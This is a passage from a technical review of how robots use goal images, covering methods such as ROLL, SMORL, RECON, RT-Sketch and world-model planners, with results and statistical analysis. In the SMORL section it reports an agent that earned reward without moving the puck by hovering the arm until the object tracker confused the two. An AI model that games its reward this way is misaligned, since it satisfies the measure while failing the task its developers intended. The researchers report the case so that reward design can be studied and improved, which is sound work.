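| Robot's hand, front to back | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| First block, left to right | 0.12 | 0.96 |
| First block, front to back | 0.15 | 0.92 |

The ordinary encoding had a coordinate that tracked the hand's sideways position, but no single coordinate tracked the block's position. The encoder could still have kept the block's position by spreading it over several coordinates. Even so, the distance between two such encodings may well depend more on the hand than on the block.

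Irrelevant details also did harm by affecting which goals the agent practised, an effect the formal argument leaves out. Lee and colleagues trained a version of Skew-Fit with the improved reward but still drew its practice goals from the ordinary encoding. The better reward helped only slightly, and only on the harder tasks. Most of the gain came from choosing better goals to practise, perhaps because an agent that draws goals from the whole encoding uses many of its attempts to practise differences that no user will ask about.

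A person still has to name the right factors. Lee and colleagues warn that mistakenly including an irrelevant factor could leave the agent blind to parts of the world, and that ignoring a factor could make some tasks slower to learn. They tested only the encoder on real images, and did not train a real robot to act on its output. For this test, they took 1,285 pictures of a real arm with five blocks under various indoor lights and had a person compare the block positions. They found that the encoder could follow the blocks without any labels for the lighting.

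### ROLL: removing the arm from the goal

The robot's arm is the one incidental detail that appears in almost every goal image. In *ROLL* (2020), Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues treated the arm as a distractor and removed it from the goal images.

The researchers first recorded 2,000 images of the arm moving at random over an empty table. A standard program learned from these what the still background looks like. Anything it did not recognise as background had to be the arm, so the researchers could train a second network to find the arm's pixels without labelling images by hand. When they later placed an object on the table, the software removed the background and then the arm, leaving only the object.

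ROLL has two encoders. One encodes the whole camera image, which gives the policy the arm's position. The other encodes only the cut-out object, and its output defines both the goal and the reward. The policy therefore has information about the arm but does not have to match the arm in the goal image. Applying a goal mask to every input would have removed this information.

Cutting out the object creates another problem because the arm often covers it. ROLL adds a network with a memory of earlier frames, trained to give the same output even when part of the object is erased from the current frame. With 85% of the puck's pixels erased, this network's average error in locating the puck was about 1 cm, compared with 3.1 cm for the encoder alone.

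ROLL learned much faster than Skew-Fit on four of five simulated tasks and ended with better results. On the fifth, opening a door, their final results were about the same. The difference was clearest in two tasks where the arm had to push a puck around a hurdle. When the goal image showed the arm and the puck in different places, Skew-Fit's policy moved the arm to its position in the image and ignored the puck. Pong found the same pattern in a policy that received exact coordinates.

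Wang and colleagues found further evidence that the reward was at fault. They compared the distance between encodings with the object's real distance from its goal. The two rose and fell together when only the cut-out object was encoded, but the link was much weaker for the whole image. When they replaced ROLL's object encoder with the whole-image encoder and kept the memory network, the policy failed to learn one of the hurdle tasks at all.

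ROLL depends on a background that doesn't change. If somebody switched on the lamp, the brighter pixels would no longer match the learned background, and the software might mistake them for an object. The book would also stay in the goal, because the software keeps every object that was absent from the empty table, without distinguishing between them. Each of the five tasks had only one object to move, so this second problem never arose.

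### SMORL: one object at a time

If an encoder can tell objects apart, a robot can practise moving one object at a time instead of trying to match a whole image. *Self-Supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-Centric Representations* (Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius, 2020) introduces SMORL, a method whose encoder lists the objects in a scene with each one's appearance and position. During practice, the software picks one object from the first image of an attempt and samples a new position for it. The reward depends only on that object's distance from the new position.

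The researchers first tested the idea without cameras. An arm had to rearrange small pucks on a table, and both SMORL and a standard learning algorithm with hindsight relabelling received the true position of every object. The methods did about equally well with two pucks. With three or four, SMORL could still move them, but the standard algorithm failed to rearrange any, even though the researchers had used more than 500 training runs to look for good settings for tasks with two to four objects. Since poor vision can't explain that failure, it suggests that learning is hard when the arm has to match every position at once, and each incidental object in a goal image adds another position to match.

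With camera images, SMORL did clearly better than RIG and Skew-Fit when the pucks started in random places. When the pucks always started in the same places, it did about as well as the better of the two. It remained well behind a policy that was given the true positions. Zadaianchuk and colleagues suspect that hidden or missed objects were part of the reason.

They also describe how one of their agents collected reward without moving the puck. An early version used the encoder's tracking to follow each object from frame to frame. The tracker assumed that two objects can't be in the same place, which is not always true in a flat picture. The agent learned to hold the arm directly above the puck until the tracker confused the two, and then moved the arm to the goal. The researchers switched to recognising objects by their appearance. Even a reward based on the right object can fail if the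 software misidentifies that object.

SMORL narrows the goal during practice but not when a user supplies a picture. It lists every object it recognises in the goal image and works through them one at a time until all are in place. Given yesterday's photograph, it would move the mug and then the book. The user could at least easily delete the book from the list, which isn't possible when a single vector represents the whole scene.

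Recent systems have kept different parts of this work. *GORDON* represents scenes as collections of objects, and *V-JEPA 2* measures the distance between encodings but does not use imagined goals.

### Goal-aware prediction: modelling only what has to change

A planner's world model has limited capacity, so it can't predict everything in a cluttered scene equally well. In *Goal-Aware Prediction*, Suraj Nair, Savarese and Finn (2020) asked which prediction errors harm planning least. (RIG's first author is a different Nair, Ashvin.) Their robot moved at random for 100,000 frames instead of practising on goals, and the software treated the last frame of each recorded stretch as the goal.

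Suppose a planner chooses the action sequence with the lowest predicted cost. Let $c_i$ be the true cost of sequence $i$, $\hat{c}_i$ its predicted cost, and $c_1$ the true cost of the best sequence. The planner's choice is guaranteed to be at most $\epsilon$ worse than the best if

$$|c_1 - \hat{c}_1| < \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad |c_i - \hat{c}_i| < (c_i - c_1) - \epsilon$$

for every sequence whose true cost exceeds $c_1 + \epsilon$. If the best sequence costs 10, a bad one costs 50 and $\epsilon$ is 5, the model may misjudge the best sequence by up to 5 and the bad one by up to 35. Accuracy matters most for good plans.

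Goal-aware prediction gives the model the goal image and trains it to predict the difference between the goal and the next frame, whereas an ordinary model learns to predict the whole next frame. If a block is in the same place in both images, the difference there is zero and the model has nothing to learn about the block. The difference also shrinks as the robot approaches the goal, so the scenes that matter most are the easiest to predict.

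The results fit the theory. Goal-aware prediction had the highest average error of the methods compared on 1,000 random action sequences, but the lowest on the ten best sequences. In 200 trials on each of four simulated tasks with blocks and a door, it succeeded more often than the alternatives, by 10 to 20 percentage points on three of the tasks. On recordings from real robots, it also lowered prediction errors for sequences that reached the goal, but just giving the model the goal image helped as much as having it predict the difference.

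This way of saving capacity could make collateral changes more likely. In one example, the goal was to move the green block, and both models were given a bad sequence in which the arm hit the other blocks. The ordinary model predicted that those blocks would move, but the goal-aware model did not represent the collision at all. A fresh goal image protects the book only if the model can predict that the arm will knock it.

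If the goal image were out of date, the book and the lamp would be part of the difference between it and the current scene, so training would encourage the model to represent them. Nair and colleagues expect the method to work less well when the light changes or distractors move, and think a person would have to indicate which differences matter.

### RECON: compressing the goal image for outdoor driving

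*Rapid Exploration for Open-World Navigation with Latent Goal Models* (Shah, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) describes RECON, a system that uses only a camera to drive a small wheeled robot to the place shown in a goal image. Its encoder keeps what helps the system choose the next action. It does not have to keep everything visible, as it would if it had to redraw the image.

The technique is called an information bottleneck. Training squeezes an input through a narrow channel, charges for everything that passes, and rewards only what is useful at the other end. For a current view $o_t$, RECON maximises

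$$I\big((A, D);\, Z \mid o_t\big) - \beta\, I\big(Z;\, O_g \mid o_t\big).$$

$I$ stands for mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. $O_g$ is the goal image, $Z$ is its compressed code, $A$ is the best next action, and $D$ is the number of time steps to the goal. The first term rewards a code from which the network can predict the action and the distance. The second term penalises the information the code contains about the goal image, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A detail that doesn't help predict the action or the distance adds to the penalty without increasing the first term, so training tends to discard it.

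Because the encoder also sees the current view, the code describes where the goal lies relative to the robot. *Learning Robotic Navigation from Experience*, a 2022 review which presents RECON as a way to explore new places, describes the code as a change in state. The robot can draw codes at random and get goals that make sense from its current position. This solves the problem that CC-RIG addressed with its context vector.

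The researchers trained RECON on 20 hours of driving in other places and tested it in eight outdoor environments, with goals up to 80 metres away. RECON took about 10 minutes on average to find the goal, compared with about 15 for the next best method, a variant of RECON that explored with random actions. They also trained a version without the bottleneck. Exploration time on a subset of the environments rose from 9:56 to 14:06 minutes, while the time for a second trip to the same goal rose only from 25.8 to 28.7 seconds. Because the bottleneck helps RECON both choose exploration goals and ignore distractions, part of the gain probably came from better exploration goals.

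A separate test dealt with outdated goal images. After RECON had learned to reach a blue dumpster in a junkyard, Shah and colleagues added trash cans, traffic cones and a car, and ran the robot in sunshine, under clouds and at twilight without letting it explore again. They show it reaching the dumpster in these conditions, but they give no success rate and did not test the version without the bottleneck for comparison. The test shows that the full system can tolerate such changes, but not that the bottleneck is the reason.

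With the same training, a bottleneck would probably discard the lamp's state, because it doesn't help predict how the arm should move. The book is harder to remove, because if the arm moved it in some of the recordings, its position in the final frame helps predict the arm's actions and the code will keep it. RECON didn't have this problem because driving to a place doesn't require the robot to rearrange anything.

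### What the scores counted

Across the experiments, agents learned faster when their goals contained no irrelevant variation. The experiments provide much less evidence about whether the trained robots avoided disturbing irrelevant things, because few of the scenes contained any.

| Method | Movable objects outside the task | What the main score measured |
|---|---|---|
| RIG | None | Distance of the objects and the arm from their goals |
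| CC-RIG | None | Distance of the one object from its goal |
| Comparisons by Lee and colleagues | Up to two blocks | Distance of the blue block from its goal |
| ROLL | None | Distance of the one object from its goal, or the door's angle |
| SMORL | None | Average distance of all pucks from their goals |
| Goal-aware prediction | Objects beside the door | In the door tasks, the door's angle |
| RECON | Obstacles to drive around | Time to find and reach the place |

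RIG's score includes the arm's pose, so a policy that put the puck in the right place and then moved its arm away would score worse. SMORL's score counts every puck because the task was to move every puck.

The pushing tasks of Lee and colleagues are the most similar to the example of the mug on the table. The arm had to push the blue block to its place in the goal image, with a red and a green block as distractors. The score did not depend on where the distractors ended up, so a policy could push the red block aside instead of steering around it without lowering its score.

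## Robot trials comparing goal images with other instructions

Several research groups have tested real robots on the same tasks with different kinds of instructions, such as a goal image, a sentence, a drawing or a pair of clicked points. The policies in these trials learned mainly by imitating people, so the cost formulas can't predict how they will respond to a misplaced book, and researchers have to run the robot to find out.

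### Photographs against drawings

A line drawing can show where objects should go, as a photograph does, but the person drawing it can leave out irrelevant objects such as a book or a lamp. In *RT-Sketch*, Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024) compared drawings with photographs as goal images for a one-armed robot on wheels. They trained it on about 80,000 recordings of people using virtual reality to steer the robot through office and kitchen tasks.

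The researchers started from RT-1, an existing policy that takes written instructions. They replaced its language input with a goal picture, which they joined to the six most recent camera images. At each step, the network moves the arm, moves the base or ends the attempt. They trained one version of this architecture with the last frame of each recording as the goal, and another with drawings of those frames. They used the original RT-1 as the language policy.

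Because drawing 80,000 scenes by hand would have been impractical, the researchers drew 500, leaving out the robot's arm, and used them to fine-tune a network that turns photographs into line drawings. They also trained the sketch policy on coloured drawings, images from an edge-detecting filter and some unaltered photographs to prepare it for different styles.

The trials covered six skills in 15 scenarios each. Every scenario had a photograph of the starting scene, a written instruction, a drawing and a goal image made by rearranging the objects by hand. Before each run, an operator used the starting photograph to put everything back in place, so all three policies faced the same scene.

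The main score was the distance in pixels between the moved object's centre and its centre in the goal image. The researchers also counted runs with excessive retrying, in which the robot kept grasping and placing objects to bring the scene closer to the goal.

| Skill | Error, language | Error, drawing | Error, goal image | Retrying, language | Retrying, drawing | Retrying, goal image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
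| Move one object near another | 5.43 | 3.49 | 3.89 | 0% | 6% | 33% |
| Take an object out of a drawer | 5.69 | 4.77 | 4.74 | 0% | 13% | 20% |
| Open a drawer | 4.51 | 3.34 | 4.98 | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Close a drawer | 2.69 | 3.02 | 3.71 | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Knock an object over | 7.39 | 5.36 | 5.63 | 0% | 13% | 40% |
| Stand an object upright | 7.84 | 5.08 | 4.18 | 6% | 0% | 27% |

The goal-image policy made excessive retries more often than the sketch policy in every skill, even though these scenes contained no added clutter. Sundaresan and colleagues attribute this to "over-attending to pixel-level details" and trying too hard to match the goal image exactly. The arm isn't precise enough for such fine adjustments, so further attempts can knock objects off the table or undo the robot's earlier progress.

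With 15 runs per skill, 33% is five runs and 6% is one. If the two policies were equally prone to retrying, a gap that large would still appear about one time in nine, so no single row of the table is convincing on its own. Across all six skills, retrying occurred in about 20 of 90 runs with goal images, 5 with drawings and 1 with language. The gap between goal images and drawings would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

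### Is pixel detail the cause of the retrying?

The way the researchers made the goal images suggests how incidental details could cause retrying. In training, the goal image exactly matched the camera view at the end of an attempt, including the arm. In the tests, a person arranged the scene for the goal image by hand, so the mug could be in the right place while the arm, a shadow or the exact angle of another object still differed. A policy that had learned to stop only when the two pictures were almost identical would keep trying. The hand-drawn sketches left out the arm, which removes one such difference.

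To prevent a related shortcut, *Goal Images Are Control Targets* crops and recolours the goal image independently of the camera view during training. If both received the same random changes, the policy could learn to match the crop and colour instead of the scene. Using separate changes shows that developers take the problem seriously, but it doesn't show that the goal-image policy in *RT-Sketch* had learned such a shortcut.

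The two policies' training images also differed in variety as well as in detail. The sketch policy was trained on several kinds of picture of the same final scenes, while the goal-image policy was trained only on photographs. The variety could itself have taught the sketch policy to tolerate small mismatches. Training the goal-image policy on equally varied photographs would have tested this.

In another experiment, the researchers gave the sketch policy pictures with different amounts of detail, in five runs each for two skills. When the task was to move one object near another, the error was 7.21 pixels with rough freehand drawings, 3.49 with traced line drawings and 3.36 with edge-detected photographs. The edge-detected photographs gave the lowest error even though they keep the outlines of objects that don't matter. Extra detail therefore doesn't necessarily make a policy less accurate,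 at least if the policy was trained on pictures of that kind. The researchers did not report how often the robot retried with each kind of picture.

Robots also retry excessively when the instruction includes no picture. In a further test, RT-1 received ambiguous or unfamiliar instructions, such as "move apple near orange" when there were several oranges, and retried excessively in 40% of runs. The goal-image policy had done so in the same share of runs when knocking objects over. The sketch policy retried excessively in 13% of runs on the scenarios given to RT-1. These policies may therefore retry excessively whenever they can't interpret the goal, and too much detail would be only one possible reason for that failure.

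### What goal images did well

The goal-image policy had lower error than the language policy in four of the six skills, and the lowest error of all three policies when standing an object upright and taking one out of a drawer. These averages vary by about 1 to 3 pixels between runs, so the smaller differences mean little. The comparison also puts language at a disadvantage. An instruction such as "move the can near the apple" allows many final positions, but the error is measured against the one in the goal image, so a run could satisfy the user completely and still have a large error.

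In the upright task, both visual policies tended to put the can in the right place and stop without standing it up. RT-1 did stand it up, but in a less accurate position. The visual policies still had low error because the score measured only the position of the object's centre. People who rated videos of the sketch policy judged that it had mostly failed at the task. A goal image can thus lead a policy to match an object's position closely but miss the change that the user wanted.

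The score is also limited as evidence about incidental details. A person measured the error in the video frame that best matched the goal, so the error would still be low if the robot put the object in place and then knocked it away while retrying. The score also covered only the object the robot was supposed to move, so it would not have counted changes to anything else on the counter.

Sixty-two people who didn't know the system gave the ratings, with 8 to 12 judging each skill from 1 to 7. They assessed whether the robot had done the task and whether it had put things in the right places. They rated the three policies about equally in most skills, so the goal-image policy's frequent retrying did not usually make it look much worse overall.

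### Adding objects that the goal image lacks

To test the effect of clutter, Sundaresan and colleagues reused the 15 scenarios for moving one object near another, adding five to nine distractor objects after setting up each scene. The goal-image policy's error rose from 3.89 to 7.95 pixels, and the sketch policy's rose from 3.49 to 4.78. The goal-image policy now retried excessively in 67% of runs (about ten), compared with 13% (about two) for the sketch policy, a difference too large to dismiss as chance. Raters also gave the sketch policy scores about 1.5 times as high.

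These results may mean that the robot was trying to reproduce incidental details. The goal images apparently came from the original scenarios and did not show the added objects, so a robot trying to match one would have had a reason to clear the counter.

The published descriptions of individual runs, however, suggest that the robot was more likely mistaking one object for another than removing objects absent from the goal image. In one run, the goal-image policy was supposed to move a blue bag of chips but picked up a blue can. In another, it picked up a green bag of chips instead of a piece of fruit. In a third, it dropped the green can it was meant to move and went for a green bag. It often alternated between picking up the wrong object and putting it down. The researchers describe the policy as confused by the unfamiliar scene.

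The added objects made the current scene differ from the goal image in irrelevant ways, and they also made the camera view harder to interpret. The sketch policy performed better with equally crowded camera views, so an unfamiliar view can't be the whole explanation. But the sketch policy had probably been trained on goals that omitted some visible objects, because people drew only the relevant ones. A goal that lacked half the objects on the counter would have been new to the goal-image policy. The test therefore shows that the goal-image policy was less robust to clutter, but not that it was trying to reproduce the clutter-free scene.

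Sketches didn't prevent every unwanted change either. In the third run, the sketch policy correctly moved the green can towards a red one but knocked the red one over.

### Photographs against clicked points

In the February 2026 pushing study by Bui and colleagues, the robot's instructions contain much less detail than a drawing. The user clicks on two points in the camera image and chooses one of three tasks. To have the robot push a block to a spot, the user clicks on the block and the spot. To have it push two blocks together, the user clicks on both blocks. To have it separate a block from a cluster, the user's clicks mark the block and the direction to push it.

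The researchers recorded 550 demonstrations on a real robot arm, with 200 each for the first two tasks and 150 for separating blocks. The blocks were identical in shape and 12 cm long. The researchers trained one policy on the demonstrations with the clicks and task label as its instruction, and another with a goal image instead. A person judged whether each test run had succeeded.

| Task | Blocks | Runs per policy | Goal image | Clicks and label |
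|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block to a spot | 1 | 20 | 60% | 85% |
| | 3 | 10 | 40% | 70% |
| | 5 | 10 | 30% | 50% |
| Push two blocks together | 2 | 20 | 60% | 70% |
| | 3 | 10 | 40% | 70% |
| | 5 | 10 | 40% | 70% |
| Separate a block from a cluster | 3 | 20 | 30% | 65% |
| | 6, in two clusters | 10 | 40% | 50% |

Bui and colleagues suspect that blocks nudged by accident when the goal images were made misled the policy. If so, the robot should have pushed those blocks towards their new positions, but they do not report whether it did.

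The hypothesis doesn't seem to fully explain the results in the first row of the table. With a single block in the scene, there was no neighbour to nudge, but the goal-image policy still succeeded less often, in 60% of runs against 85%. Whatever caused that gap could also have affected the results in crowded scenes. The clicks and label identify the block and the task directly, while the goal-image policy has to infer both by comparing two photographs. It had only 550 demonstrations to learn from, and Sundaresan and colleagues argue that the unnecessary detail in goal images makes policies need far more data to generalise.

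The results for separating blocks don't fit the hypothesis neatly either. Adding a second cluster gives the robot more blocks to disturb, but the goal-image policy's success rate rose from 30% to 40%, while the other policy's fell from 65% to 50%.

### How much ten runs can show

At three blocks, the success rates of 40% and 70% represent four and seven successes in ten runs each. The 95% confidence intervals for the true success rates are about 12% to 74% and 35% to 93%, respectively, which mostly overlap. If both policies had a true success rate of 55%, ten runs of each would still produce a gap of three or more successes about one time in four.

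Across the five crowded settings combined, the goal-image policy succeeded in 19 of 50 runs and the clicked-point policy in 31 of 50. In the uncrowded settings, the goal-image policy succeeded in 30 of 60 runs and the clicked-point policy in 44 of 60. Chance alone would rarely produce either gap, so the clicked points probably worked better than the goal images on this robot.

The hypothesis about nudged blocks needs more than that. It predicts that extra blocks will harm the goal-image policy more than the other one. The tasks of pushing a block to a spot and pushing two together provide 40 uncrowded and 40 crowded runs for each policy:

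- With goal images, success fell from 24 runs to 15, a drop of 22.5 percentage points.
- With clicks and a label, it fell from 31 runs to 26, a drop of 12.5 points.

The goal-image policy's drop with clutter is 10 points larger than the clicked-point policy's, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −19 to +39 points. Clutter could therefore have hurt the goal-image policy much more than the clicked-point policy, equally, or less. More runs would narrow the interval, but they wouldn't show whether nudged blocks were responsible, because crowded scenes are also harder to see and move through.

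### Goal images against language

Replacing a goal image with a sentence removes most incidental details, but it also removes useful information, so that comparison alone can't show which change caused a difference in the robot's performance.

*Octo*, an open-source policy trained on 800,000 robot recordings, accepts goal images or language instructions. Ghosh, Walke and colleagues (2024) report a 25% higher success rate with goal images than with language on a small tabletop arm. They think the images gave more information about how to do the task. But only 56% of the training data had written descriptions, while any recording can supply a goal image through hindsight relabelling. Ghosh and colleagues also give the shortage of descriptions as the likely reason for the difference.

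A smaller version of *Octo* did not show the same advantage. It succeeded in 80% and 90% of runs on two tasks with language, and in 70% and 90% on two other tasks with goal images. When the researchers trained it on 11 datasets instead of 25, it succeeded in 80% of runs on both language tasks but only 40% on both goal-image tasks. The goal-image tasks used objects absent from the training data for that arm, and each result comes from only ten runs. Still, the drop suggests that such comparisons depend heavily on how much varied data the policy was trained on.

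Gu and colleagues compared goal images with language and with lines drawn over the camera image to show the path of the robot's hand. They trained the policies on about 73,000 recordings and tested them on seven new skills, such as folding a towel and turning an office chair. Over 64 runs, the goal-image policy succeeded in 26%, and two language policies in 17% and 11%. The success rate was 50% with a drawn path and 67% with a path that also showed the hand's height.

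The researchers describe goal images as sensitive to backgrounds and other irrelevant details, but this sensitivity may not explain why drawn paths did better in the trial. A drawn path also tells the robot how to move, which neither a photograph of the result nor a short sentence does. It is hard to tell whether the benefit came from this added information or from leaving out the background.

The other difficulty is how the researchers obtained the goal images. For each scene, they tried different drawn paths on a separate copy of the path-following policy until one worked or they reached the limit on tries. They kept the last path for the test and used the final frame of its run as the goal image. Some goal images may therefore have shown a failed result, and a policy that reproduced one would have failed too. They also tested the path-following policy with paths that had often already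 worked for the separate copy.

Results varied widely between skills. The goal-image policy never folded the towel, while both kinds of path worked in 75% of runs. With the office chair, the goal image worked in 50% of runs and the simple path in none.

### When the arm's pose is what matters

*RT-Affordance* (Nasiriany, Kirmani and colleagues, 2024) tested goal images on a task in which the robot's pose mattered. The robot had to pick up unfamiliar types of household objects, including a dustpan, a kettle and headphones, with two or three distractors nearby. Before each run, the researchers put the robot's hand around the object, lifted it and took a photograph as the goal image. The photograph showed exactly where and at what angle to grasp.

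The goal-image policy succeeded in 6 of 25 runs and a language policy in 7. A third policy, which received a sentence and an outline of the gripper at the correct position and angle, succeeded in 19. That policy succeeded in 17 when a trained model predicted the outlines.

Nasiriany and colleagues describe goal images as over-specified, but in the failure they report, the robot often did not rotate its gripper far enough, although the image showed the right angle. The robot failed to use a relevant detail, and they do not report that it pursued the distractors. Because the outline shows the same pose more simply, this trial suggests that a policy can have trouble finding the useful part of a goal image even when it does not try to reproduce the rest.

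### Pictures and language together in 2026

More recent systems often use both written instructions and goal images. *π0.7* (2026) describes a general-purpose robot model that can receive a written instruction and generated pictures of how the scene should soon look. Adding the pictures improved its results on unusual instructions, such as picking up the object one would use to eat soup. The robot needed them to move food from a microwave to a fridge, the reverse of what it had practised. On some short new tasks, it did about equally well without them.

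The software makes each goal image from the current scene and replaces it within four seconds, so the image is less likely than a photograph taken the day before to differ from the scene in irrelevant ways. The results show that fresh goal images can help a policy a great deal, but not how the same model would respond to a stale one.

*GIFT* (2026) adds goal images to a policy that had already learned to follow written instructions, and this improved on the original policy in simulated tests. Without the written instructions, success fell to 0% for both grasping and stacking. Training also became unstable, so the failure probably reflects how much the original policy depended on language. It gives little evidence about whether the goal images contained too much detail.

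The robot in *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) arranged objects from goal images that showed human hands in place of its gripper. Its policy had been trained on recordings of both people and robots. A robot cannot reproduce a human hand, so at least some policies can use a goal image despite a prominent detail they can't match. The researchers kept the trained policy unchanged throughout their tests, so that only the goal image altered its behaviour. A test of incidental details could use the same approach.

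### An experiment that would isolate the effect

None of these trials changed an irrelevant object's position in the goal image while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could do this with the mug task by taking two photographs with the mug on the tray and the arm in the same pose, but with the book at the front of the table in one and at the back in the other. They would move the book by hand, since an image editor might change other details.

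Each run would begin with the same camera view, with the mug on the left and the book at the front. The robot would receive one of the two photographs at random, and the same trained policy would control it in both conditions. Both photographs would show the same familiar objects. Any difference in results between the two conditions could then come only from the book's position in the goal image.

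The trials would need to record where the book ended up as well as whether the mug reached the tray. If the policy is reproducing incidental details, the book should move towards the back more often when the photograph shows it there. If the mismatch merely disrupts the policy, the mug should reach the tray less often, but the book should not move consistently towards its place in the photograph. The robot might also deliver the mug correctly and then move the book, which an ordinary success score would miss.

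One photograph might be harder to interpret than the other. To check this, the researchers could repeat the experiment with the book starting at the back, so that each photograph would match the starting scene in half of the runs. A similar pair of photographs with the lamp on and off would test a detail that the robot can't change. For that pair, the researchers would mainly need to measure whether the robot kept retrying after the mug was on the tray.

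Ten runs per condition would be too few. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 70% to 40%, the researchers would need about 40 runs with each photograph, and nearly 100 for a fall from 60% to 40%. Recording which direction the book moves might give a clear answer with fewer runs, because a robot that ignores the book should hardly ever carry it to the exact place shown in the photograph.

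The experiment could also test the effect of training by comparing two policies. One would learn only from recordings paired with their own final images as goals. The other would also learn from recordings paired with final images from different successful attempts, as Bousmalis and colleagues did. If the usual practice of pairing each recording with its own final image teaches robots to reproduce incidental details, the first policy should move the book more often.

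## Measurements of what world-model planners weigh in a goal image

Unlike an imitation policy, a planner calculates a cost for every outcome it considers, so researchers can move one thing in a simulated scene and measure how much the cost changes. The book's weight of 4 in the earlier table example was made up, but in 2026 researchers measured such weights in a released planner. Others tested how background changes and distractors affect planning.

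### From goal image to action

These planners work in the same loop as *V-JEPA 2*: they predict where candidate action sequences would lead, start on the best one and then plan again. One network, the encoder, encodes the images, and another, the predictor, estimates how actions change the encoding. In the simplest version, the cost of a sequence is the squared distance between the last predicted encoding $\hat{z}_H$ and the goal image's encoding $z_g$:

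$$C = \|\hat{z}_H - z_g\|^2.$$

Most of these planners use the cross-entropy method to find a low-cost sequence. The planner for LeWorldModel, a small world model released in March 2026, draws 300 random sequences and keeps the 30 with the lowest cost. It then draws 300 more that resemble those 30, and runs 30 such rounds.

As *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) points out, this distance alone determines how the candidates rank. The cost depends only on the last predicted scene, so a sequence that knocks the book and one that steers around it have different costs only if the book ends up in a different place.

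Current systems differ mainly in the encoder. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses DINOv2, a network already trained on a large collection of images, and keeps a separate vector for each patch of the picture. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains a small encoder from scratch and compresses the whole picture into one vector. The encoder of *V-JEPA 2* learned from internet video, and its developers needed only 62 hours of robot recordings to add predictions of what actions do. All three compare the goal image as a whole, and none has a term for the object the user wants moved.

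### How much the hand counts

In *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) measured how a planner weighs the robot's arm against the object it has to move. They used JEPA-WM, a released planner with DINOv2 features, in Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks in which an arm presses buttons, opens drawers and pushes objects. For each task, they placed the arm and the object independently in 30 arrangements.

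For each arrangement they calculated two costs. One came from shifting only the hand by 5 cm. The other came from leaving only the object off target, by the task's threshold for success. Dividing the first by the second gives what they call the exchange rate:

$$\text{exchange rate} = \frac{\text{cost of shifting the hand by 5 cm}}{\text{cost of leaving the object off target}}.$$

When the rate is above 1, the planner gives a better score to a scene with the hand in the right place and the object off target than to one with the object in the right place and the hand 5 cm away. The median rate was between 2.6 and 14 in all nine tasks with objects. Comparing raw pixels gave rates of 6.3 to 35, so a learned encoder reduced the imbalance but did not remove it. The encoders SigLIP and V-JEPA 2 did about as well as DINOv2. CLIP showed no imbalance when the task was to slide a plate (a rate of 1.0),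 but its rates for the other eight tasks ranged from 1.9 to 16.

The choice of 5 cm affects these numbers, since a smaller shift would add less to the planner's cost. If the cost grew with the square of the hand's displacement, as in the table example, then at an exchange rate of 2.6 a hand error of about 3 cm would add as much as leaving the object off target. At a rate of 14, an error of about 1.3 cm would be enough, and an arm can easily stop that far from the pose in a photograph.

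The imbalance comes from the robot's patches, which filled roughly half of the image in real start and goal frames but accounted for 72 to 79% of the squared distance between the two frames. If they filled exactly half, the average robot patch contributed about 2.6 to 3.8 times as much as the average patch elsewhere. A planner could remove most of that distance by moving the arm to its final pose without touching the object. Policies had done this in the 2020 work on ROLL, which is why ROLL excludes the arm from the reward.

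The encoder's features contained the object's position precisely enough to tell success from failure, but the plain distance gave that information too little weight. Sakib and colleagues fitted a linear readout, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, and it located the object with an error of 0.14 to 0.77 times the success threshold. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in a reproduction of LeWorldModel, where an agent moves between two rooms. A readout of the agent's position correlated with the true position at 0.99, while the planner's cost correlated with the true distance to the goal at only 0.43. That scene has no arm to dominate the image, so a whole-image distance can use good information badly for other reasons too.

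Sakib and colleagues did not measure the relative weight the planner gives to an unrelated object such as the book. Their procedure could measure it by moving the book while the hand and the mug stay in place, then checking how much the planner's score changes.

### Planning with perfect predictions

A planner can also fail because its predictions are wrong. To rule out this cause, Sakib and colleagues ran every candidate sequence in a copy of the simulator and had the planner encode and score the true final frame. They tested six object tasks, with 12 episodes each.

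The planner solved none of the 72 episodes. It closed a drawer every time and succeeded in 96% of attempts at a task that only required moving the hand to a position, so the search itself was working.

They then changed only the target, replacing the final goal image with the frame 20 steps ahead in a recorded demonstration of the same episode. With this target, the planner solved 65 of the 72. It solved 6 of 12 in the pushing task, where half of the earlier failures remained, and 59 of 60 in the other five tasks.

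The mug example shows why this helps. In the photograph of the finished scene, the arm has already let go of the mug, so the robot can match the arm fastest by moving straight to that pose. A frame from 20 steps ahead may show the demonstrator's hand closing on the mug or carrying it. The cost still depends mostly on the hand, but following the hand's recorded path makes the robot pick up the mug and carry it.

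Sakib and colleagues call this result a privileged upper bound. The demonstration starts from the same scene as the test and already contains a solution, which a robot in a new situation would not have. The planner also had a perfect simulator. The new target was both closer in time and on a route that had worked, so the jump from 0 to 65 doesn't show how much of the original failure came from the weight given to the arm.

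Another remedy is to keep the final goal and replace the distance with a better cost function. Sakib and colleagues tried several, again with perfect predictions.

| What the planner minimised | Object episodes solved, of 72 |
|---|---|
| Original distance to the final goal image | 0 |
| Learned estimate of the time left until the goal | 0 |
| Learned progress cost, one round of training | 40 |
| Learned progress cost, two rounds of training | 49 |
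| Original distance to a demonstration frame 20 steps ahead | 65 |

The time estimate failed because it mostly reflected how long the arm would take to travel. The progress cost measures the distance between the hand and the object until they touch, and then the distance between the object and its goal, so it doesn't reward the arm's final pose. Sakib and colleagues trained it on scenes the planner had produced, and it reached 68% success after the second round. Between the two rounds, success at pressing the button rose from 3 to 10 of 12, but success at opening the drawer fell from 10 to 3.

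When the learned predictor replaced the simulator, success with the progress cost dropped to almost zero. This cost depends on whether the hand has made contact, and the predicted encodings were not precise enough to show that. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* reports a related failure. Its learned cost had been fitted to encodings of real frames but had to score predicted ones. With the original developers' network, it succeeded in 34% of trials, compared with 70% for a simpler linear cost. A cost with better weights can therefore require more precise predictions than the crude distance did.

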